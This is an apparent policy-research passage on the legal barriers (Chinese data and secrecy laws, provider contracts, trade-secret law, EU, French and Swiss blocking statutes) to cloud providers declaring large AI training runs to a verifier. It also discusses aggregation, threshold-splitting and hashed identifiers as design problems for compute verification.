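Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China from providing data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without approval from the "competent authorities". Article 41 of the privacy statute has the same rule for personal information. Article 36 matters more here because it covers all data, including the number of chips, and has no minimum amount, so it applies even to a single job record.

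The approval rule also seems to apply when a provider volunteers its declarations. The article's first sentence is about how the authorities handle foreign requests, but the ban is in the second sentence, which mentions providing data but not requests for it.

The US Commerce Department would probably count as a law-enforcement body, because the Chinese term, *zhifa jigou*, includes administrative agencies that enforce regulations as well as the police. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) says Article 36 may also cover requests from foreign parties collecting evidence for a civil dispute.

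An international inspectorate in Vienna has a better argument that neither article applies to it. Both refer to "foreign" bodies, and Article 12 of the privacy statute mentions international organisations separately from other countries, so the drafters could have added them to Article 41. The GDPR's Article 48 leaves a similar gap. An inspectorate that only checked facts and reported them to its members would also look less like an enforcer, because it would have no power to punish anyone.

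But its findings could lead its members to impose sanctions, and a Chinese official might object that an inspectorate which passes records to Washington is indirectly giving them to the Commerce Department. Officials would have the advantage in this dispute, because the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress has the final say on what a Chinese statute means. A cloud company would also be unlikely to defend a narrow reading against the government that licenses it.

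The penalties give a provider little reason to break Article 36. The National People's Congress set the ordinary fine at up to 1 million yuan, rising to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) if the consequences are serious. These fines are small compared with a $43 million job, but in serious cases the authorities can also suspend the business or revoke its licence, and fine the responsible staff up to 500,000 yuan each.

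Article 36 does not name the authority that gives approval. It requires the authorities to handle requests under China's treaties or according to "equality and reciprocity". An AI agreement would fit the reciprocity principle, since the verifier in Vienna would receive American declarations as well as Chinese ones.

Detailed certification rules and an amended Cybersecurity Law with heavier fines took effect in January 2026, but neither appears to have relaxed the approval rule. Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, begins his account of China's blocking statutes with Article 36.

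Article 36 applies only to data stored in China. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, in countries such as Malaysia. If the Hangzhou company rented chips there, and the Malaysian data centre kept the only copy of the job record, Article 36 would not apply.

### State secrets and espionage

The Data Security Law leaves state secrets to a separate State Secrets Law, last revised in 2024. Under that law, information becomes a state secret when officials classify it through a set procedure because its disclosure could harm national security or interests. State secrets can cover science, technology and the economy as well as defence.

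The Hangzhou company's training run would not normally be a state secret. A run by a military laboratory on the same chips could be, and the provider might not know who was behind the account. If it is unclear whether a record is secret, the secrecy authorities decide, so a cautious provider would ask them first.

The 2024 revision also requires organisations to protect data that become secret when combined. This is a problem for a verification system, which needs a complete list, because the national total could be a state secret even if no single provider's records are.

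The Counter-Espionage Law covers more than classified information. Since July 2023, its definition of espionage has included illegally providing foreign organisations with "documents, data, materials or items" related to national security or interests. Only illegal transfers count, so a provider with approval is protected. Without approval, the employee who sent the declaration would risk prison. Under China's Criminal Law, the sentence for illegally supplying state secrets or "intelligence" to a foreign body is normally five to ten years, but can be life. "Intelligence" includes unpublished information that concerns national security, even if nobody has classified it.

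These laws have already made companies nervous about ordinary research. In May 2023 Chinese state television showed security officers raiding offices of Capvision, a consultancy that puts clients in touch with industry experts, and accused the firm of helping foreign clients obtain secrets. An inspector who asked a data-centre engineer what a cluster was for would be doing something similar to what those clients did, so a treaty would have to protect both the inspector and the engineer.

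### Who operates an American cloud in China?

The approval rule also binds foreign companies' businesses in China, but Chinese companies operate the best-known American clouds there. Chinese licensing rules have long kept foreign companies from running public cloud services on their own. Beijing Sinnet Technology operates Amazon's cloud in Beijing, Ningxia Western Cloud Data operates Amazon's cloud in Ningxia, and 21Vianet operates Microsoft's. The American company supplies the technology and the brand, while the customer signs a contract with the Chinese operator and opens an account separate from the global service.

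If the Hangzhou company rented its chips from Amazon's cloud in Beijing, Sinnet would therefore be the provider that had to declare the job. A US agency could not easily avoid Article 36 by asking Amazon in Seattle for the Chinese customer's account records, as it might for records in Ireland, because Amazon would not normally hold them there. An agreement that placed duties on "US cloud providers" would not cover the job.

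Since 2024 China has let foreign companies wholly own data-centre businesses in a few pilot areas, including parts of Beijing and Shanghai. Such a business would still need the same approval, because it would be an organisation in China.

### How US inspectors got access to Chinese audit papers

The nearest precedent for approving regular disclosure to a foreign verifier comes from accounting. Auditors, like cloud providers, hold detailed records about their customers. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms, both American and foreign, that audit companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China restricted its inspections for over a decade.

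China's stated reasons were mainly national sovereignty and the protection of state secrets, according to WilmerHale's *PCAOB and China Reach Agreement on Sharing Information*. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took action against the Chinese affiliates of the biggest audit firms for withholding their papers. The firms replied that Chinese law forbade them to comply. A judge ordered a six-month ban on four of them in 2014, and the four settled the next year for $500,000 each.

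China loosened its restrictions slightly in 2013, when it agreed to share documents for investigations. That July, its securities regulator prepared to hand over one company's audit papers, as Ropes & Gray reported in *Chinese Securities Regulator Announces Plans to Produce Documents in Ongoing Big Four* (2013). By then, more than 100 Chinese companies on US exchanges had faced questions about their accounts. A pilot inspection of one Chinese audit firm followed in 2017, and from 2019 the Chinese side repeatedly proposed joint inspections. Xinhua presents this history as proof of China's good faith in *证监会坚决反对将证券监管政治化* (2020), whose title accuses Washington of politicising securities regulation.

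Congress was not persuaded and passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, which threatened to ban trading in a company's shares if China obstructed inspections of its auditor for three years in a row. About 200 companies worth $1–2 trillion were at risk, according to the SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*.

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and its finance ministry. According to the PCAOB's *China Agreement* (2022), the PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect. Its inspectors would see complete audit papers and keep what they needed, and they could interview anyone involved in an audit. However, they would handle some items, such as personal information, under "view only" procedures, according to *Statement by Chair Gensler on Agreement Governing Inspections and Investigations*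 (Gensler, 2022). Inspectors could therefore read an employee's details without routinely taking away a copy. The same procedure might suit the engineer's name in our declaration.

The two governments described the deal differently. The PCAOB said it would choose its targets without consulting the Chinese authorities, while the Chinese regulator said the two sides would coordinate plans in advance, as CFO Brew noted in *The US and China say they've reached agreement on audits* (2022). The Chinese side also stressed that the deal was reciprocal, according to China Justice Observer's *China and US Sign Audit Oversight Cooperation Agreement*.

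The PCAOB then tested the agreement by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. The PCAOB (2022) chose the types of audit that China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned enterprises. Inspectors read thousands of pages, and the Chinese authorities handed over two large batches of documents on time and without redactions. In December the board voted that, for the first time, it had complete access.

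Chinese officials were involved throughout. They transferred the documents, and the securities regulator arranged for witnesses to appear after the PCAOB gave it a list. The national authority could have removed material, but by the PCAOB's account it removed nothing.

The PCAOB gained access before China finished changing its rules. Confidentiality rules from 2009 required either that Chinese regulators lead on-site inspections of overseas listings or that foreign regulators rely on Chinese results. A draft in April 2022 dropped this requirement, as GlobalCapital reported in *CSRC eases accounting inspection rule*. The final version took effect in March 2023, three months after the PCAOB's vote. Under it, audit papers produced in China must still stay there unless the authorities approve their removal, and foreign inspectors must go through official cooperation channels.

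Information from the inspections soon led directly to two cases against PwC firms, according to *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB's Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*. Chinese researchers Che and Zuo (2023) warned in *Research on data security in China-US stock audit cooperation* that the cooperation could send important data abroad and let US bodies pass it on.

The arrangement has lasted, though US officials still doubt it. In February 2026 the SEC's chair told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the deal, according to Roland's *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026). In October the PCAOB's chairman visited mainland China for the first time, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met the securities regulator in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections*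 (2026).

### Would China approve AI declarations?

The audit dispute suggests that approval depends more on politics than on the wording of Chinese law. China opened the papers once refusing had more serious consequences, although the law was by then stricter than it had been for most of the years when it refused. The Data Security Law and the privacy statute had both taken effect in late 2021. The securities regulator began passing on documents for new US investigations in April 2022, four months before the protocol.

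China would need a comparable reason to join an AI agreement. Chinese companies wanted American investors, and Congress could cut off their access. The United States has no obvious equivalent leverage over a cloud provider in Inner Mongolia whose customers and investors are all Chinese. Access to advanced foreign chips might work as an incentive, but China is trying to end its dependence on them. Matching declarations from the United States may work better, because China has at least as much interest in American training runs as the United States has in Chinese ones.

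China could also protect its most sensitive companies by withdrawing them from US exchanges. Five state-owned companies moved to delist shortly before the protocol, according to Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022). Losing them was tolerable because audit inspections exist to protect investors in listed companies. But an AI agreement that let state laboratories opt out would exclude the developers that foreign governments worry about most.

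Audit papers also contain different information from cloud declarations. They mainly concern the past finances of commercial companies, and the PCAOB looked at eight audits in its first round. A declaration regime would cover every large job and reveal the locations of the clusters, some of which the armed forces might use. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* noted China's emphasis that the inspections were of auditors, not the listed companies, which could be a ground for limiting what inspectors learned about the companies. Cloud declarations could not rely on that distinction, because their purpose is to report on the tenant.

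China's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention is more encouraging. China has declared its chemical plants for decades, through a national authority in its industry ministry, and has accepted hundreds of international inspections at industrial sites on the mainland. Chinese regulations require the companies to report, so they know their declarations are legal. The treaty places the same duties on the United States.

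## What do contracts, trade-secret law and blocking statutes forbid?

China's approval rule covers company data as well as personal data. Europe and the United States have no rule that broad, but contracts and trade-secret law protect companies' information there, and a few European statutes restrict what information people may give to foreign authorities. These rules matter most for the part of the declaration that the GDPR does not cover: the Paris company's name, its bank account, and the chips, hours, site and estimated computation of its job.

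### What the largest providers promise

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google run the largest American clouds. Their standard terms generally protect content more strictly than records about the customer.

In its customer agreement, AWS (2026) promises not to disclose a customer's content to any government or third party unless the law or a binding order of a governmental body requires it. It also promises to notify the customer of any such order, unless doing so would be illegal. Content includes whatever the customer uploads and any results the customer computes, such as a finished model. The customer's name, email address and billing information count as "Account Information", which the agreement leaves to AWS's looser *Privacy Notice* (2025). That notice allows AWS to release account information when it believes this is "appropriate to comply with the law", or to protect the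 security of AWS, its customers or others.

Neither document clearly covers the chips, hours or site of a job. These details aren't content, the customer didn't supply them to open an account, and they aren't personal information if the tenant is a company. The agreement's confidentiality clause protects only AWS's information. AWS may therefore never have promised to keep chip-hours secret for a tenant on the standard terms, though a tenant spending $43 million would probably negotiate a stricter contract or a separate non-disclosure agreement.

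A tenant that filed its own declaration, as BSA suggested, might break the same clause. The clause forbids customers from disclosing non-public information about AWS's technology and makes no exception for disclosures that the law requires. That might prevent a tenant from telling a verifier which building houses its chips or how AWS has connected them.

Microsoft's terms protect usage records better. Under the April 2025 edition of its data protection addendum (Microsoft now offers one dated November 2026), Microsoft may disclose personal data, content and the customer's other confidential information only if the customer directs it to, the addendum provides for it, or the law requires it (Microsoft, 2025). A customer contract from Microsoft (2024) defines confidential information as non-public information that a reasonable person should understand to be confidential, which surely includes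 the details of an unannounced training run.

The addendum also requires the law in question to respect fundamental rights and go no further than is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Microsoft promises not to give anyone "direct, indirect, blanket, or unfettered access" to the data. A monthly report with a fixed list of fields would probably not breach this promise, because it gives nobody access to Microsoft's systems. But a customer could argue that a report on every large customer is "blanket" in the ordinary sense.

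Google classes account details, payments, settings and usage records as "Service Data", separate from what customers store. A contract that Google (2019) used for US government customers let either side disclose the other's confidential information with written consent or in response to legal process. The disclosing side had to make commercially reasonable efforts to notify the other first. The term "legal process" describes an order to one company better than a standing duty to report, though a court would be very unlikely to penalise Google for obeying a statute.

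All these terms were written with police requests in mind. When an authority asks for a business customer's data, Microsoft tries to redirect the authority to the customer. Doing the same with a verifier would defeat the purpose of checking the customer's own account of its work. Requests for business customers' data are also rare. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 190 demands for enterprise customers' data and had to hand over non-content data in 49 cases. A declaration regime with a low threshold could require more disclosures than that in a month.

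### When does the law "require" a disclosure?

Suppose Ireland joined a treaty on AI declarations but passed no implementing law. Under the Irish constitution, an international agreement becomes part of domestic law only if parliament decides it should. The Irish subsidiary would therefore have no legal duty to declare the job, and a contract that allowed only disclosures "required by law" would still forbid the declaration.

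In the United States, some treaties take effect as domestic law on their own, and others need a statute to implement them. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to enforce an international court's judgment because the treaties behind it were of the second kind and Congress had passed no such statute. A treaty could in principle bind American companies directly, but one that copied the Chemical Weapons Convention would bind only states, and a company cannot rely on a duty that a treaty places on its government. The same problem would arise in France, even though ratified treaties take precedence over statutes there.

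A foreign order is harder to classify because AWS's exception refers to "a governmental body" without specifying which government's. A provider could therefore argue that an order from any government is enough. An Irish court would probably ask whether the order legally bound the company that made the promise. An order from the US Commerce Department would bind the parent in Seattle, but the Paris company's contract is with the Irish subsidiary. On its page about the 2018 CLOUD Act, titled *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, AWS also commits to challenging demands that are overbroad or conflict with EU law, and to disclosing no more than the minimum necessary.

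The same law allows executive agreements under which foreign authorities can send orders straight to American providers, but these agreements would not support routine declarations either. The US Justice Department, as quoted by AWS, says each order must target specific individuals or accounts and "bulk data collection is not permitted". A verifier therefore could not use an agreement to get a monthly list of everyone who had rented 10,000 chips, though a foreign prosecutor might use one to ask about the Paris company in a criminal case.

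A voluntary accord does not meet the exception. If a provider promised several governments that it would report its largest tenants, that promise would not excuse breaking an earlier promise to a customer, because the provider would have chosen to make it. The provider would have to change its customer contracts first.

How much a provider would owe for a breach depends on the contract. AWS excludes liability for lost profits and limits other claims to what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months, which would be about $43 million in our example. For EU customers of its Luxembourg subsidiary, however, neither limit applies to wilful misconduct, which would probably include knowingly sending a declaration in breach of contract.

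### Can providers write disclosure into their terms?

A provider could avoid a breach by adding a clause that lets it declare large jobs. AWS could do this almost immediately, because its agreement allows it to change the terms by posting a new version, which customers accept by continuing to use the service. But AWS promises in its privacy notice not to materially weaken the protection of personal information it already holds without informing the affected customers and giving them a choice.

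Microsoft and Google have less freedom to change their terms. Microsoft's April 2025 addendum fixed the data protection terms for the length of a subscription, although Microsoft could modify or withdraw a product in a country whose government imposed a conflicting requirement. Google can change its data processing addendum for commercial reasons only if the changes don't loosen the restrictions on how it processes customers' personal data (Google 2026). Both companies would find it easier to add the clause to new contracts than to existing ones.

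In the United States, a clear contract clause would be a defense to a claim for breach of contract and could serve as the customer's consent under the Stored Communications Act. Whether it would also count as consent to a government search is less settled. Lu describes *United States v. DiTomasso*, a 2014 ruling in New York that dealt with two companies' policies. The judge found consent in the policy that made clear the company would actively help the police, but not in the one that mentioned law enforcement only in passing. The legal scholar Orin Kerr thinks terms of service should not count as consent to a search at all, partly because hardly anyone reads them.

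That last objection is weaker for a company whose lawyers have negotiated a $43 million contract. A clause would probably be enforceable against the Paris company if it named the verifier, listed the fields and gave the reporting dates, but it might not be if it only mentioned "cooperation with competent authorities".

Consent covers less under EU law. The Paris company can agree to the release of its own business information, but not of its engineer's personal data. Under the EU's Data Act, a 2023 regulation on access to data, an unfair data clause is also not binding on a company if another company imposed it without negotiation. The Act presumes a clause is unfair if it lets the stronger party use the other's data in a way that significantly harms the other's legitimate interests, particularly if the data contain trade secrets.

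A standard clause that let a provider send customers' training records to a foreign government would be open to this challenge. The provider could reply that it had negotiated the clause, or that the declaration contained too little information to do significant harm. An EU implementing law would be a better defence, because a clause that reflects mandatory EU law is not unfair under the Act.

Some tenants are not free to agree to disclosure. US defence contracts have long contained a clause that forbids the contractor to release even unclassified information about the contract to outsiders without a contracting officer's written approval. If an AI developer rented the 10,000 chips for a Pentagon project, the clause could cover the job's size, purpose and dates. Another standard clause restricts what a cloud provider may do with information it creates while handling government data, but does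 not cover its ordinary financial records. The provider might therefore be able to disclose its invoice for the chips but have to withhold detailed machine readings. If the work is classified, secrecy law also applies.

A verifier cannot easily accept an exemption for these tenants, because a government could hide a training run by putting it under a defence contract. The verifier would have to count the chips some other way or persuade the government to approve a limited disclosure.

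### When is a job record a trade secret?

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 and US federal law define a trade secret in similar ways. The information must be secret, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A trade secret doesn't have to be a formula or a design.

The Paris company's job record could easily have commercial value. A rival could use it to guess when the new model was due and bring forward its own release. The rival could also learn from the site where the company had secured scarce capacity, and try to rent the rest of the building. A sequence of declarations would reveal more than a single one. For example, three short runs followed by a 90-day run would suggest that the company had finished its experiments and settled on a design.

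Much of this value disappears when the company releases the model, because outsiders can then test it and some developers publish how much computation they used. A declaration filed six months after a run would therefore be much less likely to disclose information that is still secret than one filed at the start, but it would come too late to stop a forbidden run.

The tenant may struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret. If its only contract was AWS's standard agreement, a defendant could point out that the tenant let a supplier hold its chip-hour data without a promise of confidentiality. A tenant with Microsoft's terms, or its own non-disclosure agreement, would have a much stronger claim.

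A customer's name is less likely to be a trade secret, because many AI companies announce their cloud suppliers in press releases. But the name could qualify if the customer had kept the relationship confidential, and the provider might claim its customer list as its own trade secret.

### Lawful disclosure in Europe and the United States

Under the EU directive, it is unlawful to disclose a trade secret without the owner's consent and in breach of a duty of confidentiality or a limit on its use. The owner can ask a court to stop further disclosure and award damages. However, disclosure is lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it, and the directive expressly leaves in place rules that require companies to reveal secrets to public authorities in the public interest.

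EU law already contains such a duty for AI developers. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations in training. The run in our example is three times that size, so the Paris company would have to tell the Commission the run's approximate scale, even if it considered this a secret. An implementing law could place a similar duty on the Irish subsidiary, but an American or Chinese statute could not, because the directive recognises only EU and national law.

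Without an implementing law, the provider would have to rely on an exception. One exception protects people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. It might cover a warning that a tenant was secretly training a banned model, if the ban applied to that tenant, but it would not cover routine reports about customers who had done nothing wrong.

Liability under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the main US civil statute, also depends largely on consent and duties of secrecy. If the disclosure was wilful and malicious, a court can award damages for the actual loss plus up to twice that amount. The Act does not restrict the lawful activities of US government bodies, and it protects individuals who report a suspected crime in confidence to a US official, but not those who report to a foreign government. The Stored Communications Act does the reverse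 for customer records, treating disclosure to foreign governments more leniently than disclosure to US ones.

The greater danger for the Seattle parent is criminal liability. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it an offence to send someone a trade secret without authorisation, knowing that it is a trade secret and that sending it will benefit a foreign government. Individuals face up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. Companies face a fine of up to $10 million or three times the secret's value to them, whichever is greater. The Act covers conduct abroad if the offender is American or if part of the offence took place in the United States.

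The Justice Department normally uses the economic espionage offence against people who steal technology. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of the offence for taking confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers to benefit China. A provider that openly files a chip count with a verifier is not stealing technology. But the wording of the offence does not require theft in the ordinary sense, and a foreign government would clearly benefit from learning when American developers train their models and at what scale.

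If the verifier were an international body, prosecutors would have to show that the provider knew a foreign government would benefit. That would be easy if the body passed declarations to its members. If the tenant had consented, the provider would have a good defence, because the disclosure would be authorised. The Justice Department would also probably not prosecute a company for taking part in a verification system that the United States had joined. A provider would face a real risk of prosecution if it reported American tenants to Beijing without a treaty, a statute or the tenants' consent.

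### Laws against giving company data to foreign authorities

Contracts and trade-secret law protect the customer, who can usually waive that protection. Blocking statutes also protect the state's interests. They forbid people to give certain information to foreign authorities except through approved channels, often even if the customer consents. The EU, France and Switzerland have the following rules.

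| Law | What it restricts | Approved channel | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act, Article 32 | Foreign governments' access to non-personal data held in the EU, where it conflicts with EU or national law | An international agreement, or a foreign decision that meets strict conditions | Each member state sets its own |
| French Law 68-678 | Giving foreign authorities business or technical information that could harm France's essential interests, or evidence for foreign proceedings | A treaty or international agreement | Six months in prison and €18,000, or €90,000 for a company |
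| Swiss Criminal Code, Article 271 | Carrying out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil | Permission from the Swiss government | Three years in prison, more in serious cases |
| Swiss Criminal Code, Article 273 | Making a Swiss business secret available to a foreign authority, organisation or company | The owner's consent, and the government's if national interests are at stake | Three years in prison, more in serious cases |

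### Article 32 of the EU Data Act

Article 32 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is aimed specifically at cloud providers. It requires them to take adequate technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where this would conflict with EU or national law. It covers all non-personal data that providers hold there, so it seems to include their own job records as well as customers' files.

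The article therefore does not ban every declaration. The Irish subsidiary must first check whether another rule forbids the disclosure. The regulation's preamble gives trade secrets, national security and contractual confidentiality as examples of what such rules protect. If the Paris company had agreed to the declaration and no security interest was involved, there might be no conflict, and the subsidiary could send the six company-level fields. If the chip-hours were a trade secret and the company objected, the subsidiary would have to prevent the transfer.

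Like the GDPR's Article 48, the Data Act gives orders from foreign courts and authorities legal force only under an international agreement. Without one, a provider that would risk breaking EU or national law by complying may do so only if the foreign legal system meets three conditions. It must require the order to be reasoned, proportionate and specific, for instance by linking it to particular suspects or infringements. It must let a court review the provider's objection, and it must allow that court to take account of interests that EU law protects.

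A duty to report every job above a threshold would probably fail the first condition, because it doesn't target a suspect. An American order about one suspicious run could meet it. The provider may ask a national authority for an opinion, and must do so if it thinks the order could affect national security or defence. It can refuse the order if the opinion is negative or does not arrive within a month. If it complies, it must hand over only the minimum and normally tell the customer first.

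An international inspectorate would find it harder to argue that it is exempt here than under the GDPR. The rules on orders refer only to "third-country" authorities, but the general duty to prevent access covers "international and third-country governmental access". That wording could easily include a body that several governments run together.

No authority appears to have punished a provider under Article 32 yet. Each member state sets its own penalties, so the risk could vary considerably between, for example, Ireland and France. The article has already had some practical effect, because the Data Act requires providers to describe on their websites the measures they take against foreign governmental access. A provider that sent undisclosed monthly reports to the US government would contradict that description.

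### The French blocking statute

France passed Law 68-678 in 1968 and widened it in 1980, largely to resist American demands for evidence. The law now bans disclosing economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information to a foreign public authority if doing so could harm French sovereignty, security, public order or essential economic interests. It also bans seeking or supplying such information as evidence for foreign judicial or administrative proceedings, whether or not disclosure could cause harm.

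The law binds French citizens and residents, along with managers and employees of companies that have a head office or branch in France, wherever the disclosure takes place. In our example, it would not obviously bind an Irish manager at the Dublin subsidiary, but it would bind a French colleague in the same office who sent the declaration. It would also bind the Paris company's staff if the company filed the declaration itself.

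The company's name and registration number are in a public register, so disclosing them alone could hardly harm France. The chips, hours, site and computation are more sensitive if the tenant is one of the country's few developers of large models. A French official might well decide that disclosing the timing and scale of its main training run would harm an essential economic interest. Routine declarations would probably fall outside the second ban, because nobody would be collecting them for a particular case, but follow-up questions about a suspected violation could fall within it.

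Since 2022, a company that receives a foreign request has had to report it to SISSE, the economy ministry's economic security office. SISSE gives an opinion within a month on whether the bans apply. It can tell a provider that a disclosure is harmless but cannot authorise one the law forbids. However, both bans are expressly subject to treaties and international agreements, so an AI treaty that France joined could allow such disclosures without any amendment to the statute.

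Prosecutors have rarely used the French blocking statute. The one well-known conviction dates from 2007, when France's highest court upheld a €10,000 fine on a French lawyer who had sought information for a lawsuit in California. US courts have noted how rarely the statute is enforced, and the Supreme Court had already held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that it did not prevent an American court from ordering French companies to produce evidence. A provider could probably afford the fine, but its employees would take the threat of prison more seriously.

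### The Swiss Criminal Code

Swiss law would matter if the provider moved the job to a data centre in Zurich or the tenant were a Swiss company. Switzerland is outside the EU, so an EU implementing law would not override Swiss law.

Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code protects the state's monopoly on official acts, which include gathering evidence for a foreign authority. Whether an act is official depends on its nature rather than on who performs it, so a private employee can commit the offence. In 2021 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of an asset management firm who had taken client files to the US Justice Department as part of the firm's effort to avoid prosecution. The Court accepted that a company may hand over information about itself, but not non-public information about third parties that a foreign state should obtain through official legal assistance.

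Under this distinction, a Swiss developer could probably tell a foreign verifier about its own training run. A provider in Zurich that reported the same run would be giving a foreign authority non-public information about its customer, so it should first seek permission from the relevant federal department. The article applies only to acts on Swiss territory, so a provider might try to avoid it by sending the records from Dublin, but it would still have to be careful about collecting them in Zurich for that purpose.

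Switzerland also applies Article 273 to acts committed in other countries, so moving the transfer abroad does not avoid it. The article covers business secrets with a sufficient connection to Switzerland, and Swiss courts interpret "business secret" broadly. A customer relationship can itself be a secret, so even naming a cloud customer may breach the article. In 2015 the Federal Criminal Court sentenced Hervé Falciani, who had taken client data from HSBC's private bank in Geneva, to five years in prison in his absence for a serious breach of Article 273.

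A Swiss tenant can consent to the release of its own secrets if no one else's interests are involved. Signed consent might therefore be enough under Article 273 for an ordinary commercial training run, but the provider would still need official permission under Article 271 if it was acting for a foreign state. A tenant working for the Swiss army or a nuclear operator could not waive the national interest, and the government would have to approve the disclosure under both articles.

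## Do aggregation and pseudonyms take the records outside these laws?

Most of the laws discussed so far protect information about a particular person or company. A provider could therefore try to make its declarations less specific by reporting totals over several tenants or jobs (aggregation), or by replacing names with codes that can't be linked back to the tenant without separate information (pseudonymisation).

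The GDPR protects only living people, so a provider can keep most of our declaration outside it by leaving out personal details, without using aggregation or pseudonyms. These techniques matter more for company secrets, for customer records under US law, and when the verifier needs to know that two jobs belong to the same customer.

### When a total identifies one tenant

Statistical offices face a similar problem when they publish figures on industries with few companies. Under a minimum-count rule, they publish a total only if enough companies contribute to it, often at least three. With only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. Under a dominance rule, they also withhold a total if the largest one or two contributors account for more than a set share of it.

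Suppose three tenants used AI chips at the Irish data centre during the 90 days in our example.

| Tenant | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Paris company | 21.6 million | 90% |
| A university | 1.8 million | 7.5% |
| A games studio | 0.6 million | 2.5% |
| Total | 24 million | 100% |

The total meets a minimum count of three, but it is only 11% higher than the Paris company's own figure. The university could subtract its own 1.8 million chip-hours from the total and estimate the company's figure to within 3%. Some offices withhold a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within, for example, 10%.

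A statistical office would withhold the total for this site. It might also have to withhold another site's total, so that nobody could work out the missing figure by subtracting the other sites' totals from a national total. Under the same rules, a verification system would receive totals for sites where little was happening but not for the sites with the largest jobs.

Combining more sites protects tenants better. If Ireland's AI tenants used 60 million chip-hours in a year, the Paris company would account for 36% of the national total, which many dominance rules would allow. The verifier could still conclude from the total that nobody could have completed a run of 10^26 operations in Ireland alone that year, because 60 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation come to about 8.6 × 10^25 operations. But for a country with ten times as much computing, the verifier could not rule out such a run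 from the national total.

Frequent reports also undo some of the protection. When a tenant starts using 10,000 chips, the site's monthly total rises by about 7.2 million chip-hours, and it falls again when the job ends. Anyone who compared successive totals could estimate when the job started, how long it lasted and how many chips it used.

Totals can be personal data. In its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the EDPB notes that analysts have many ways to extract information about individuals from figures that seem to describe only groups. If such a method could work on a total, the total may relate to those individuals. For example, a small cluster's total may relate to an independent researcher who was its main user.

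### How chemical declarations use totals

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires national totals in addition to declarations for individual plants. For each Schedule 2 chemical, a member state reports how much the country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the previous year. For Schedule 3 chemicals such as phosgene, it reports production, imports and exports. The state breaks down the import and export figures by partner country.

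If a country has only one phosgene plant, the national total reveals that plant's output. This matters less than it would for a statistical office, because the Technical Secretariat receives the plant's own declaration anyway. The totals let the Secretariat compare countries' reports. If one state reports exporting 500 tonnes to another, which reports importing only 300, the Secretariat can ask both to explain the difference.

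A cloud agreement could use a similar comparison. Ireland would report the chip-hours that its data centres sold to French customers, and France would report the chip-hours that its companies rented in Ireland. A large gap would suggest that someone had left out a job, and neither government would have to name a customer. This would only be an additional check, because a verifier could not rely on national totals to find a particular training run, just as the Convention doesn't rely on them to find a particular chemical plant.

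### The job that nobody has to report

Suppose an agreement requires providers to report every job above 10^26 operations, and a developer wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26. It rents about 12,900 H100-class chips from each of three providers for 90 days and performs 4 × 10^25 operations with each. The whole job exceeds the threshold, but no provider has to report its part.

Site totals would include these operations but mix them with other tenants' work. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not be enough either if the reports left out names, because the verifier would see three jobs of 4 × 10^25 operations and could not tell whether the same developer ran them all.

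Recording the rate of computation, as Heim and colleagues propose, would catch some versions of this scheme. For example, providers could also be required to report any tenant whose chips can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days at normal utilisation. A developer that trained its model in three 30-day stages, moving to a new provider for each, would need about 38,600 chips at each provider and would exceed that rate. But if each part took 90 days, whether the parts ran at the same time or one after another, each provider would see only 40% of the reportable rate.

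Running the parts at once is technically harder, because chips at different providers must exchange updates over much slower connections than those inside a cluster. It may also leave traces. Heim and colleagues point out that providers already meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, which can help show whether machines elsewhere took part in the same training run. A developer that trained in slow stages could avoid most of this traffic, because it would only have to move the partly trained model twice, and a provider could easily mistake those transfers for a backup.

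Totals are better for checking the provider than for checking its customers. Baker and colleagues describe a system in which secure chips would check whether the computing declared for a data centre adds up to the amount estimated from power meters and other sensors. This would not require any tenant's name, but it is not ready to use, partly because predicting a workload's power consumption is still an open technical problem. If the system worked, it could expose a provider that left chip-hours out of its report, but not our developer, because all three providers would have reported their totals honestly.

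### Replacing the name with a code

To add up the three parts, the verifier needs to know that they belong to the same tenant, but it may not need the tenant's name. Each provider could send a code instead.

Providers could make the code with a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, so all three providers would get the same code if they hashed the developer's name. There is no practical way to calculate the text from the string alone.

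The verifier could still find the name by guessing. Perhaps a few hundred companies could run a job this large, and the verifier could hash all their names in less than a second and look for a match. Company registration numbers would be more reliable than names, which people spell in different ways, but they are no harder to guess. A French company number has nine digits, and an ordinary computer can hash every such number within minutes.

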